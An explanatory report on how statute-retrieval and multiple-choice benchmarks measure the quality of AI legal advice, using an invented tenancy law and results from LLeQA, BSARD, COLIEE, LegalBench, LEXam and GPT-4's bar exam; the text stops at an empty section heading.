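# How well statute-retrieval and multiple-choice tests measure the quality of AI legal help

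## Legal consultation and the tests used to judge it

In a legal consultation, a person describes their legal problem and gets advice on where they stand and what to do. Lawyers, law clinics and advice charities hold these consultations. People now also take their problems to AI systems, chiefly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A lay user is someone without legal training who asks about their own problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, point out that lay users often describe their problem vaguely or incompletely and often lack the expertise to check the advice they get.

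Researchers and developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In legal benchmarks, the system usually has to find the statute that applies or pick the right answer from a list. People choosing or approving a legal assistant will probably see these scores first. How well the scores measure the quality of its advice depends on what advising involves and how much of it the tests cover.

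### The stages of a consultation

An adviser has five things to do:

1. Establish the facts: what happened, when, what papers exist, and what the client wants.
2. Identify the legal issue, which means turning the client's story into a question that the law answers.
3. Find the law on that question and apply it to the facts.
4. Say what to do, and by when.
5. Say when the client should see a lawyer, or a more specialised one.

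The stages don't always run in order. The law determines which facts matter, so an adviser who finds an exception in stage 3 has to go back to stage 1 and ask whether the client falls under it.

People who examine lawyers take the early and late stages of a consultation as seriously as the legal analysis in between. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets the exam for becoming a solicitor in England and Wales. Under the SRA's *Assessments in SQE2*, a candidate spends ten minutes with an email that indicates what a client has come to discuss, then 25 minutes interviewing the client. An assessor plays the client and marks only skills such as listening, questioning and explaining, so a candidate who knows the law perfectly can still do badly in the interview. The candidate then has 25 minutes to write up the interview, and markers check the note for all the relevant information, appropriate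 next steps, and correct and comprehensive application of the law.

Judges of one client-interviewing competition use eleven *Assessment Criteria*, only one of which concerns the accuracy of the legal analysis and advice. Others cover the client's goals, feasible courses of action, and whether the lawyers helped the client make an informed choice. The University of Illinois (2025) gives its student competitors a very similar list, under which they must develop a "reasonably complete and reliable description of the problem". According to the NCBE's *Preparing for the NextGen UBE*, the new American bar exam has also covered client counseling and advising since July 2026, with performance tasks alongside the multiple-choice questions.

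Stage 1 is hard because clients give unreliable accounts of their own cases. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clients who are ambiguous, omit critical facts, or deliberately hide facts that hurt their case. Clients also misuse legal terms. A person may insist that someone "defrauded" them when nothing in the story meets the legal definition of fraud. An adviser who accepts the client's label will start stage 2 with the wrong question.

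In *Measuring What Matters*, Margaret Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, reports on 46 community members who tried AI legal help tools and 21 legal professionals who ranked the qualities of a good answer. Accuracy was necessary but not enough, because people also needed a concrete next step. The most harmful errors were procedural, such as a wrong filing deadline or the wrong court. Both groups were small and gave opinions about what helps and harms, so the study doesn't show how anyone's case turned out. Hagan also rates a slightly less precise answer with clear steps above a precise answer without any. That seems to go too far, because a slightly imprecise deadline can be a wrong one, and Hagan's own finding suggests that such procedural errors do the most harm.

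Advice to advisers conflicts on stage 5. The Legal Design Lab's *Presentation Criteria*, a list of qualities to look for in legal answers, includes a warning to consult a local lawyer before acting. Yet Hagan found that heavy use of such warnings can discourage people from acting at all, since most people who seek legal help online have no lawyer to consult. The two are compatible if the adviser is specific. For example, "Ring the tenants' advice line before Friday if you owe more than two months' rent" is more useful than "consult a lawyer".

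### Two kinds of test

In a statute-retrieval test, the system gets a question and a collection of laws and must return the articles relevant to the question. The reference answer, meaning the answer scored as correct, is the set of articles that someone marked as relevant beforehand. The score depends on how many of these articles the system returns and how high it ranks them. In a multiple-choice test, the system picks from listed answers, one of which is the reference answer. A yes/no test is a multiple-choice test with two options.

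COLIEE, a long-running competition for legal AI, combines retrieval with question answering. A system first retrieves the articles of Japan's Civil Code that bear on a statement from the bar exam, then decides whether the statement is true. *TUSI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Persian legal questions, argues that short hypothetical questions with binary answers can't show whether a system can explain and cite the law in a real consultation. Other benchmarks omit retrieval. LegalBench, for example, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, supplies the relevant legal text in the prompt.

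These formats are practical because a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, every system faces the same questions, and nobody has to pay a lawyer to read the output. Multiple choice is also common outside law. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Forty percent used multiple choice for at least some items, and 18.5% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% set complete real-world tasks.

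### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Shepard (2016) quotes the definition agreed on by the main American professional bodies in testing, which requires evidence and theory to support the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Validity therefore depends on how a test is used, and the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

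The British driving theory test, described in the government's *Theory test*, has multiple-choice questions followed by videos in which the learner spots hazards on the road. *Pass mark and test result* lists the pass marks as 43 out of 50 for the questions and 44 out of 75 for the videos. A learner who gets 50 out of 50 almost certainly knows the rules of the road, but that score shows little about whether they can park or pull out into fast traffic. The theory test is still useful for deciding who may take the practical test, which a learner can do within two years of passing. It would be a mistake to grant licences based on the theory score alone.

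Bean and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, where people are more tempted to treat a written test as proof of practical ability because often no practical test exists. Two of the kinds of validity they distinguish are useful for law. Content validity is whether a test covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, so a legal benchmark could lack it by leaving out stages of the consultation. Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the real setting, so a benchmark could lack it by wording its questions as no client would. Only 53.4% of the papers in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

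### One tenancy problem in three forms

Suppose a country whose tenancy law includes these two provisions:

- Article 12. A landlord who wishes to end a tenancy must give the tenant 60 days' written notice.
- Article 14. Article 12 does not apply when the tenant's rent is two months overdue.

The law is invented, but real tenancy laws work similarly. According to DLA Piper's *Termination of leases*, a German landlord must normally give at least three months' notice, but can terminate without notice if the tenant has not paid for two consecutive months. In England, according to the government's *Grounds for possession* guidance, a landlord who wants to sell has had to give four months' notice since May 2026, while four weeks are enough if the tenant owes at least three months' rent. The tenant must owe that much on both the day of the notice and the day of the hearing, so a tenant who brings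 the debt below that amount before the hearing defeats that ground, although the court may still order eviction on another. For a tenant in arrears, the most valuable advice in the consultation may be how much to pay before the hearing, and that advice belongs to stage 4.

Here is the invented law as a multiple-choice item:

> On Monday, a landlord gives a tenant a letter ending the tenancy that Friday. The tenant's rent is one month overdue. Can the landlord end the tenancy on Friday?
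>
> A. Yes, because the notice is in writing.
> B. Yes, because the tenant is behind with the rent.
> C. No, because the landlord must give 60 days' notice.
> D. No, because a landlord can never end a tenancy without the tenant's consent.

The reference answer is C. The question is decent because a system that recalls the exception in article 14 but not its threshold will choose option B.

As a retrieval query, the same problem looks like this:

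> What notice must a landlord give to end a tenancy, and when does the requirement not apply?
>
> Relevant: article 12, article 14.

And here is what the tenant types:

> my landlord says i have to be out by friday. can he do that?

Neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct reply to that message, because the answer depends on two facts it omits. If the rent is two months overdue, article 14 removes the 60-day notice requirement and the landlord probably can. If it isn't, the landlord must have given written notice at least 60 days before Friday, which the tenant may have received and forgotten. A question that omits a fact on which the right answer depends is called underspecified. A competent adviser would ask the tenant about the rent and any notice, or else answer for each possibility. With Friday so close, the adviser would also tell the tenant to look for a letter tonight, add up the unpaid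 rent, and not pack on the landlord's word alone.

Set beside the message, the other two forms turn out to contain a good deal of finished work.

| Stage | What the multiple-choice item has already done | What the retrieval query has already done |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Supplied every fact that matters, including the one month of arrears, and left out the rest | Removed the particular facts, so that none can be missing |
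| Identify the issue | Put the legal question outright | Named the issue in the law's own terms, and mentioned that an exception exists |
| Find and apply the law | Narrowed the possible conclusions to four, one of them correct | Fixed the collection to search, and with it the country; the system never applies what it finds |
| Say what to do and by when | Ended the task before this stage | Ended the task before this stage |
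| Say when to see a lawyer | Ended the task before this stage | Ended the task before this stage |

Both formats also guarantee that there is something correct to find. An exam candidate knows that one of the four options is right, and therefore that the facts on the page are enough to decide the case. A statute-retrieval system can likewise assume that the collection contains something relevant. The tenant's message offers neither guarantee. The most useful reply to it is "How far behind are you with the rent?", but a scoring rule that accepts only the letters A to D would mark that wrong.

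The tenant's message also shares almost no words with article 12 except "landlord". The retrieval query contains "notice" and "tenancy", but the message contains neither.

*Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks asks whether to stop paying rent. The paper compares the answers that four tasks would require. An issue-spotting task requires labels such as "Constructive Eviction", a rule-application task requires a finding that the defect is a material breach, and a consultation task in the style of an older benchmark requires citations to the California Civil Code. The paper's own task requires practical steps, such as sending the landlord a written notice with a seven-day deadline and paying the rent into an escrow account instead of just withholding it. The last answer is plainly the most useful to the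 tenant. But the tenant never mentioned California. Whoever wrote the consultation question supplied the state, and any answer about rent depends on which state the tenant lives in.

Narrow formats are useful for testing one part of a consultation at a time. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers measure the components of a complex ability separately, and a test that supplies the facts isolates knowledge of the law. If a system fails the tenant, it helps to know whether it missed article 14 or never asked about the rent. But the score for one component should not be treated as a score for the whole consultation.

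*From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that statute-retrieval and multiple-choice questions lack the varied wording and uncertain facts of real consultations. On this view, a high score on either kind of test is weak evidence that a system can advise a lay user well.

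## What a statute-retrieval score measures

A statute-retrieval test covers half of stage 3 of the consultation: finding the law, but not applying it.

### From a query to a score

Systems often search the main codes of one country. For each query, a lawyer or other expert labels the relevant articles in advance, and a program compares a system's ranked list with those labels.

Test builders define "relevant" differently. According to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), a paper by a competing team, COLIEE counts an article as relevant if it entails the yes or no answer, alone or together with other articles. Experts can still disagree about which articles meet this definition. If a question concerns a tenant who has always paid on time, one expert might label only article 12, while another might also label article 14 because someone has to rule out its exception.

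Most systems rank articles in one of two ways. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores an article by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each article into lists of numbers, and ranks articles by how close their numbers are to the query's. Unlike keyword search, dense retrieval can match "kick me out" to "end a tenancy".

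The earlier tenancy query was "What notice must a landlord give to end a tenancy, and when does the requirement not apply?", and its labels are articles 12 and 14. If a system ranks article 12 first, four irrelevant articles next, and article 14 eighth, the usual metrics are as follows.

- Recall at k is the share of the relevant articles that appear in the first k results. Recall at 5 is 1/2, or 0.5. Recall at 10 is 2/2, or 1.
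- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant article. Article 12 is in first place, so it is 1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all queries.
- Precision is the share of the returned articles that are relevant. In the first five results it is 1/5, or 0.2. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't earn a high F1 by returning the whole civil code.

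Papers often multiply these figures by 100. Here are three possible lists for the same query, scored on their first five results:

| Relevant articles in the first five | Recall at 5 | Reciprocal rank | F1 | What an adviser would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 in first place | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | The 60-day rule, with no sign of an exception |
| Article 14 in first place | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | The exception, which mentions article 12 by number |
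| Articles 12 and 14 in second and third place | 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | The rule and its exception |

An adviser who sees only article 12 will tell the tenant that the landlord must give 60 days' notice. That advice is right if the tenant owes nothing and wrong if the rent is two months overdue, but recall is 0.5 in both cases. A tenant with overdue rent who relies on the advice may spend the week doing nothing when they should be raising money or looking for somewhere to stay.

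An adviser who sees only article 14 is safer than one who sees only article 12, even though their scores are identical, because article 14 refers to article 12 but not the reverse. Reciprocal rank is the most misleading of the three metrics here, since it ranks the only complete list last. The *TUSI* paper defends mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by arguing that finding a key provision early helps the reasoning that follows. That is true when one article settles the matter, but recall is a better guide when the answer is a rule with an exception.

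Some systems follow cross-references to fill such gaps. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking...* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a COLIEE entry that adds any article cited by one it has already found. That entry would find article 12 after finding article 14, but not the reverse. The system built for *TUSI* follows links in both directions, so it would also find the exception, article 14, from the rule, article 12. Following links this way raised recall at 5 by up to 8 percentage points, though articles with many links also bring in irrelevant ones.

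### LLeQA, a test on Belgian law

The questions in LLeQA, the dataset presented in *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis, 2023), come from Droits Quotidiens, a Belgian non-profit that explains the law to lay people. Its website has a page for each of thousands of common legal questions, with a plain-language answer by a jurist and references to the relevant laws. LLeQA uses those references as its labels.

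The researchers collected about 2,550 questions. They merged duplicates and dropped questions whose references were missing, were too vague (a whole law or book, for example) or pointed to a statute outside their collection. That left 1,868 questions, over a quarter of them about housing. The median question has two relevant articles, as the tenancy query does.

Systems tested on LLeQA search 27,942 articles, of which only 8% are relevant to at least one question in the test. Nearly half of those come from five statutes. This concentration is partly realistic, since most people's legal problems fall under a few laws. But a system trained on LLeQA's questions could do well by learning which articles tend to be answers, and the test can't measure how it would handle a problem under the other 92%.

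| System | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | MRR at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 17.4 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| mE5-large, a general dense model, used as it came | 16.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| CamemBERT, a French dense model, trained on LLeQA questions | 48.6 | 60.6 | 60.0 |

The large jump came from training on questions of the same kind. The general dense model did no better than keyword search in the first five results. *A Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset in French* (Louis and Spanakis, 2022) reports a more extreme example from an earlier test with the same source, in which CamemBERT found 4.2% of the relevant articles in its first 100 results before such training and 71.6% after it. A high retrieval score may therefore reflect training on the test's own style of question, and the gain may not carry over to what users type.

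The trained model's MRR is well above its recall at 5. The model often puts one relevant article near the top but leaves more than half of the relevant articles out of the first five results. So a system can find article 12 and miss article 14 on real questions too. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five results can't include all the relevant articles for a question that has eight, but only about a fifth of the questions have five or more. The scores may also be slightly too high, because they come from the 201 questions of the development set, which researchers normally use for tuning.

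"Interpretable" in the paper's title means that the system must mark the paragraphs that support its answer so that a reader can check them, not that anyone can see how the model reached its conclusion. Marking paragraphs helps a tenant with a long article to read, but LLeQA had few examples for training a model to do it. Jurists had cited specific paragraphs for only 10.4% of the questions, and the researchers set those aside as the test set. For the rest, they gave GPT-3.5 the question, the answer and the relevant articles, and asked it to pick out the paragraphs that mattered.

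GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 47.5 against the jurists' choices, compared with 15.3 for picking paragraphs at random and 27.2 for always picking the first. GPT-3.5's training labels were therefore much better than chance but still often wrong. Louis and colleagues accept this, arguing that exact labels matter less in examples shown to a model in its prompt. However, none of the four models they tested learned to mark paragraphs, and the best F1 was 3.5. They attribute this partly to the missing articles and partly to the models' tendency to make things up. The article-level retrieval scores don't depend on GPT-3.5, since jurists chose those articles themselves.

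### What the filters remove

A retrieval test can't score a question that has no article attached, so every test builder has to drop some questions, and the dropped ones are not a random sample. If the tenant writes "he's changed the locks, who do I ring?", the best answer is a phone number, so the question would never enter the test. Neither would a question on which the jurist could only cite the tenancy act as a whole, although that may be the kind of complicated problem where a tenant most needs help.

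The earlier Belgian test, BSARD, started with more than 3,200 questions from Droits Quotidiens, about a third of them duplicates, and kept 1,108. Its 22,633 articles come from 32 codes and leave out thousands of articles in decrees and ordinances. Louis and Spanakis acknowledge that some questions stayed in with only part of their original references. Keeping such a question is worse than dropping it. If article 14 belonged to a decree, the reference answer would be article 12 alone, and a system that missed the exception in article 14 would get full marks. LLeQA reduces the problem by adding 4,183 articles from 34 other acts that the jurists often cite.

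Louis and Spanakis also point out that statutes can't settle every question. Their example is a landlord who asks whether they can evict tenants for making too much noise. No article defines how much noise is too much, so the landlord would need to look at past court decisions.

Other builders have left far more questions out of their retrieval scores. Housing Statute QA, a test on American housing law, has 6,853 questions with at least one supporting statute and another 9,297 for which its builders could not identify one. RegLab, the Stanford lab that publishes the test, offers the second group for testing what models know without searching. That is better than deleting those questions, but the retrieval score still covers only about 42% of the total.

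*TUSI* started with about 608,000 questions that Iranians had asked lawyers online and kept 1,999, or about one in 300. A question was kept only if the lawyer's answer cited one of a chosen set of laws. A language model then checked that the cited articles were relevant and sufficient, and that the answer relied on them. A legal expert reviewed random samples, and the filter was adjusted until the expert was satisfied. The questions come from real consultations, which is a big advantage over exam questions, but the test leaves out any that a lawyer answered without citing an article. For example, it would exclude a question if the lawyer only advised calling the other party and offering half, even if that was the best advice.

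### Current results

COLIEE's statute task has the highest scores. The Civil Code has only 725 articles, and the 2026 test had 82 statements. The task was retrieval only until 2025, but *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation* (Satoh, 2026) requires teams to submit the yes/no answer along with the articles.

Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, report that all five leading runs had a recall of 1, meaning they found every relevant article. COLIEE scores the lists of articles by F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight: 5PR/(4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Their own best run won with 78 correct answers out of 82 but had an F2 of only 0.22. The run by the team JNLP came second with 74 correct answers and had an F2 of 0.78. With recall at 1, those scores imply a precision of about 5% for the winner and 40% for JNLP, which means the winner returned close to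 20 articles per statement and JNLP two or three.

Which list is better depends on who reads it. A language model can read 20 articles in seconds, and the extra ones did not visibly harm the winner, but a tenant checking the advice would have to read all 20 to find the one that matters.

Alshehri and colleagues' systems, built on keyword search, had a recall of 0.94 to 0.98, but their best run answered only 79.3% of the statements correctly. After the competition, they gave the same retrieved articles to a larger model, and accuracy rose to 91.5%. In the companion task, where the organisers supply the right articles, another of their systems reached 96.3%. So the hard part of COLIEE is now applying the law. Each statement is worth 1.2 percentage points, so small gaps between teams mean little.

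Results on larger collections look very different. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built Housing Statute QA from a database in which legally trained researchers had answered questions about each state's eviction law and cited the statutes. The collection has about 1.8 million passages, but for each question the system searches only the relevant state's laws, which contain between about 11,000 and 156,000 passages.

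The builders also split each multiple-answer question into several yes/no questions, so some of the cited statutes may not be relevant to every new question. They therefore calculated recall in two ways. The generous version counts a success if the system finds at least one cited statute, and the strict version requires all of them. Within the first ten results, keyword search scored 40.8% on the generous version and 18.3% on the strict one. E5-large-v2, a general dense model, scored 50.6% and 24.4%. A list with article 12 but not article 14 would score 1 on the generous version and 0 on the strict one, while ordinary recall would give 0.5. The strict version is too harsh when a cited statute is irrelevant, but the generous one would hide the mistake that hurts the tenant.

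| Test | Questions scored | Articles or passages searched | Relevant law found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSARD | 222 | 22,633 | 74.8% in the first 100 results; keyword search 51.3% |
| LLeQA | 201 | 27,942 | 48.6% in the first 5; keyword search 17.4% |
| Housing Statute QA | 6,853 | 10,676 to 155,974 per state | At least one cited statute in the first 10 for 50.6% of questions; all of them for 24.4% |
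| COLIEE 2026 | 82 | 725 | 100% for the leading runs, in lists of varying length |
| *TUSI* | 509 | 7,261 | 41.2% in the first 5 |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking these tests, or systems tested on different ones. Recall never falls as the list of results gets longer, so BSARD's 74.8% recall in 100 results is a poor guide to recall in the first five. Other tests use different metrics. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), which covers 82,508 articles, reports how often the first result is right.

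The size of the collection doesn't fully explain the differences in scores either. The Persian collection is about a quarter the size of LLeQA's, but its best score is lower. One likely reason is that its queries are clients' own long accounts, which share very few words with the law.

Long accounts are also difficult because they often raise several issues at once. A tenant who stopped paying because the landlord never fixed the boiler would need the law on repairs as well as articles 12 and 14. *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (2026), a paper on Saudi family law, describes retrieval for long stories that fall under several laws as unexplored. Its method splits the story into disputed issues, then searches for the law on each one.

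### When the labels are wrong

A retrieval score treats the expert's list as complete. Evidence from American unemployment law suggests that Louis and Spanakis are too optimistic in arguing that a skilled expert could eventually find every relevant article and score perfectly.

Each year, teams of attorneys spend more than six months compiling the US Department of Labor's survey of state unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research tools on 1,647 yes/no questions with reference answers from that survey. One tool, STARA, agreed with the survey on 83% of them. When the researchers rechecked the statutes, they found that many of STARA's apparent errors were correct answers based on provisions the attorneys had missed, such as self-employment assistance in five states. With the reference answers corrected, STARA's accuracy was 92%.

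Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, and they rechecked only its errors. The two commercial tools, Westlaw AI (58%) and Lexis+ AI (64%), might also have scored higher after a recheck. Even so, anyone can verify the omissions by reading the statutes. Retrieval tests can have similar omissions, and a system that finds an article the expert overlooked will lose precision for it.

Labels can also go out of date. Housing Statute QA mostly uses state laws as they stood in 2021. This doesn't affect comparisons of search methods, since every system searches the same text. But the score can't show whether a product searches current law, so a buyer has to check that separately. An assistant that still relied on England's notice periods from before May 2026 could give a tenant the wrong date to leave by.

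### The case for testing retrieval

Despite these problems, a retrieval score is useful. An assistant that works from the wrong articles can be right only by luck or from memory, and its memory may contain outdated law or another country's law. Zheng and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o-mini retrieved statutes raised its accuracy on the housing questions by 23.5 percentage points. The benefit depends on the model. In the same study, the small model Llama 3 8B gained only 20 points even when it received exactly the right passages. At that rate, finding the right law for another 10% of questions would add about two points to answer accuracy.

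Scoring retrieval is also cheap and exact once the labels exist. The labels are expensive, but builders pay for them only once. Louis and Spanakis valued their 3,200 labelled questions at over €105,000, assuming ten minutes of a jurist's time for each.

A separate retrieval score also makes failures easier to trace. If the assistant tells a tenant with two months of arrears that the landlord needs 60 days, the developer can check whether the search retrieved article 14. If it didn't, the search needs fixing; otherwise, the model misread the article. Such errors are fairly common, and Afane and colleagues found misread exceptions in every tool they tested.

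Low recall is a good reason to reject an assistant that relies on retrieval. A system that can't find article 14 when the query almost explicitly asks for an exception probably won't find it when a tenant writes "my landlord says i have to be out by friday". High recall is a much weaker reason to accept an assistant, because it still has to find out about the arrears and apply the exception correctly.

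Some benchmark builders have dropped retrieval because systems did so badly at it. *ALARB* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning in Arabic, first tested whether systems could find the articles that applied to the facts of a court case among all the available regulations. After very poor results, it switched to four-option questions, each with one article the court had cited and three distractors. A system can do well on those questions without being able to find the article itself.

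## What a multiple-choice score measures

Multiple-choice tests cover applying the law to the facts, the half of stage 3 that retrieval tests leave out. But they supply the facts, the issue and the possible answers, so the system only has to recognise the right conclusion.

The earlier tenancy item shows how much the list of options helps. A reader with no legal training can rule out option D, because few legal systems would forbid a landlord from ever ending a tenancy without the tenant's consent. Options A and B make the tenant leave after four days, which seems harsh. That leaves C, and the reader gets full marks without having heard of article 12 or article 14. Option C also gives the figure of 60 days, which an adviser would have to produce unaided.

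### Correcting for guessing

Some correct answers are luck. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks blindly among the n options on the rest. On average its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. On a yes/no test, the same 70% becomes 40%. The COLIEE entry that judged 79.3% of its yes/no statements correctly has a corrected score of about 59%.

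Correcting scores for guessing doesn't change the order of systems on a single test if every question has the same number of options. It matters when someone compares tests with different numbers of options, or interprets 50% on a yes/no test as knowledge of half the law.

The correction for guessing assumes that a system either knows the answer or has no idea, but most systems have partial knowledge. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 rank the four options on each multiple-choice question of the American bar exam. In contract law, its first choice was right 88% of the time, and one of its first two choices was right 97% of the time. A system that can always rule out two wrong options and then guesses will score 50% on average, or 33% after the correction, without knowing any answer outright.

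Plausible wrong options, like B in the tenancy item, lower scores. If every question had one, a system that always chose it would score 0%, which the formula converts to −33%.

### Exam questions and classification tasks

*JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao et al., 2019) takes its questions from China's National Judicial Examination, which people must pass to become lawyers or judges. According to *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020), a survey of legal AI, the dataset has 28,641 questions and comes with 79,433 articles that may help to answer them. The dataset separates knowledge-driven questions from case-analysis questions. "How much notice must a landlord give?" would be knowledge-driven, and the tenancy item would be case analysis. Some questions have several correct options. With four options and any combination allowed, there are 15 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the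 time, compared with 25% when only one option is correct.

On a professional exam, the best systems of 2019 answered about 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for skilled people and 64% for unskilled people. The machine score is now only of historical interest. But since unskilled people got almost two thirds of the questions right, careful reading and common sense probably earn a good part of the marks.

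*LegalBench* (2023) is broader, with 162 tasks that cover six types of legal reasoning. Legal professionals contributed the tasks. Most are classification tasks, in which the system picks a label from a fixed set, so they work like multiple-choice questions. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large language models, counts 89,485 items in LegalBench and groups the tasks under five headings.

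| Type of task | Tasks | Items | Closest stage of a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting legal issues in a set of facts | 17 | 11,599 | Identify the issue |
| Deciding whether and how a rule applies | 5 | 9,809 | Find and apply the law |
| Drawing a conclusion from facts and rules | 12 | 2,227 | Find and apply the law |
| Interpreting statutes, contracts and cases | 118 | 59,611 | Find and apply the law, in part |
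| Understanding how legal arguments work | 10 | 6,239 | None |

Two thirds of the items test interpretation, much of it commercial. The two largest families of tasks, CUAD and MAUD, concern contracts and company mergers and make up 72 of the 162 tasks. Skill at reading merger agreements is of little use in helping a tenant. No heading covers establishing the facts, telling the client what to do or referring them to a lawyer.

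A few LegalBench tasks ask for a free-form answer, and one of them includes an underspecified question. Vals AI, a company that tests new models, describes it on its leaderboard *LegalBench* (2026). The question asks where the American rules of civil procedure describe notice requirements, and the reference answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, mentioned Rule 4 as another rule with notice requirements, and got no credit. A lawyer would have asked which kind of notice was meant, and Vals AI concedes that the question is tricky because it only implies notice of a lawsuit.

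### LEXam: more options and open questions

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *LEXAM*, from 340 law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The current version has 4,696 multiple-choice and 2,841 open questions, in German and English.

Each multiple-choice question gives a scenario and two to five statements, and the system has to say which statements are true. The options are combinations such as "i and iii" or "none of the statements". Fan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from all the wrong combinations, so they could vary the number of options. They tested seven models on 385 five-statement questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, keeping everything else the same. Results for four of the models are shown here, with accuracy in percent and the score corrected for guessing in brackets.

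| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 (58.1) | 51.6 (44.6) | 45.2 (41.6) | 35.6 (33.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 (47.9) | 48.6 (41.2) | 40.4 (36.4) | 33.0 (30.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 (44.8) | 36.1 (26.9) | 28.9 (24.2) | 16.0 (13.3) |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 (38.3) | 36.4 (27.3) | 22.6 (17.4) | 21.8 (19.3) |

In each row, the figures in brackets fall by 17 to 31 points as the number of options rises from 4 to 32. They would stay level if a short list helped only by making lucky guesses more likely.

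Partial knowledge can explain a drop of this size. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so a list of 32 options contains every possible answer and provides no clues about which is right. A system that is sure about two of the statements and has no idea about the other three can rule out 24 of the 31 wrong combinations. If it picks at random among the remaining options, it will get about 70% right with four options and 12.5% with 32. After the correction for guessing, those scores are about 60% and 10%. A system that never knows the whole answer could therefore get a corrected score of 60% on the four-option test.

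Fan and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to guessing and misleading cues, and warn that standard multiple-choice tests may overstate models' abilities. Some of the drop may occur simply because 32 combinations of numerals are easy to mix up. The ranking also changed with the number of options. DeepSeek-V3 came third of the seven models with four options and last with 32, although the gaps around third place were small enough to be due to chance.

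Three language models mark each written answer to an open question against the professor's own answer, and the lowest mark counts. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 averaged 70.2 out of 100 on the open questions and got 62.7% of the four-option questions right. Open answers can earn partial marks and multiple-choice answers can't, so the two scores don't show which format is harder. They therefore don't quite support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle particularly with open questions.

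Choosing a model by its multiple-choice score alone can mean picking the one that writes worse answers. On 16-option questions, GPT-5-nano got 28.9% right and Gemma-3-12B got 14.9%, but on open questions Gemma averaged 41.3 and GPT-5-nano 27.3. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B both got about 30% on the 16-option questions but were 12 points apart on the open ones. The open questions also cover more international law and are more often in German, so the format may not explain all of these differences.

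LEXam's human baseline is only two people, a law student and a jurist with doctoral-level training. They answered 30 four-option questions on Swiss law and got 60% and 80% right, respectively. A sample this small supports only the conclusion that GPT-5 probably scored closer to the student than to the jurist.

### GPT-4 and the American bar exam

The best-known multiple-choice result in law dates from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had scored in about the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, which candidates in most American states have had to pass to practise. The multiple-choice part has 200 questions, with just under two minutes for each, and is worth half of the 400 points. Six essays and two longer practical writing tasks make up the other half.

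Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right. Human candidates averaged 68%, and an early version of ChatGPT scored 49.2%. After the correction for guessing, the scores are 68% for GPT-4, 57% for human candidates and 32% for ChatGPT. With the written parts included, GPT-4 scored about 297 points, and 270 is enough to pass in the vast majority of states that use the exam.

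Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted GPT-4's multiple-choice score but not the claim that its overall result was in the top 10%. That ranking appeared to rest on a chart of candidates who sat the Illinois exam in February, most of whom had already failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 45th among those who passed.

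Compared with people who passed the bar exam, GPT-4 scored at the 69th percentile on multiple choice but the 15th on the written parts. The written score is doubtful because the lawyers who marked it had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were the model's.

The prompt also affected the score. Martínez found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples and tailored instructions. That difference is larger than GPT-4's lead over the average candidate. A multiple-choice score should therefore be reported with the prompt used, especially since a tenant is unlikely to include worked examples.

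### Scores in late 2026

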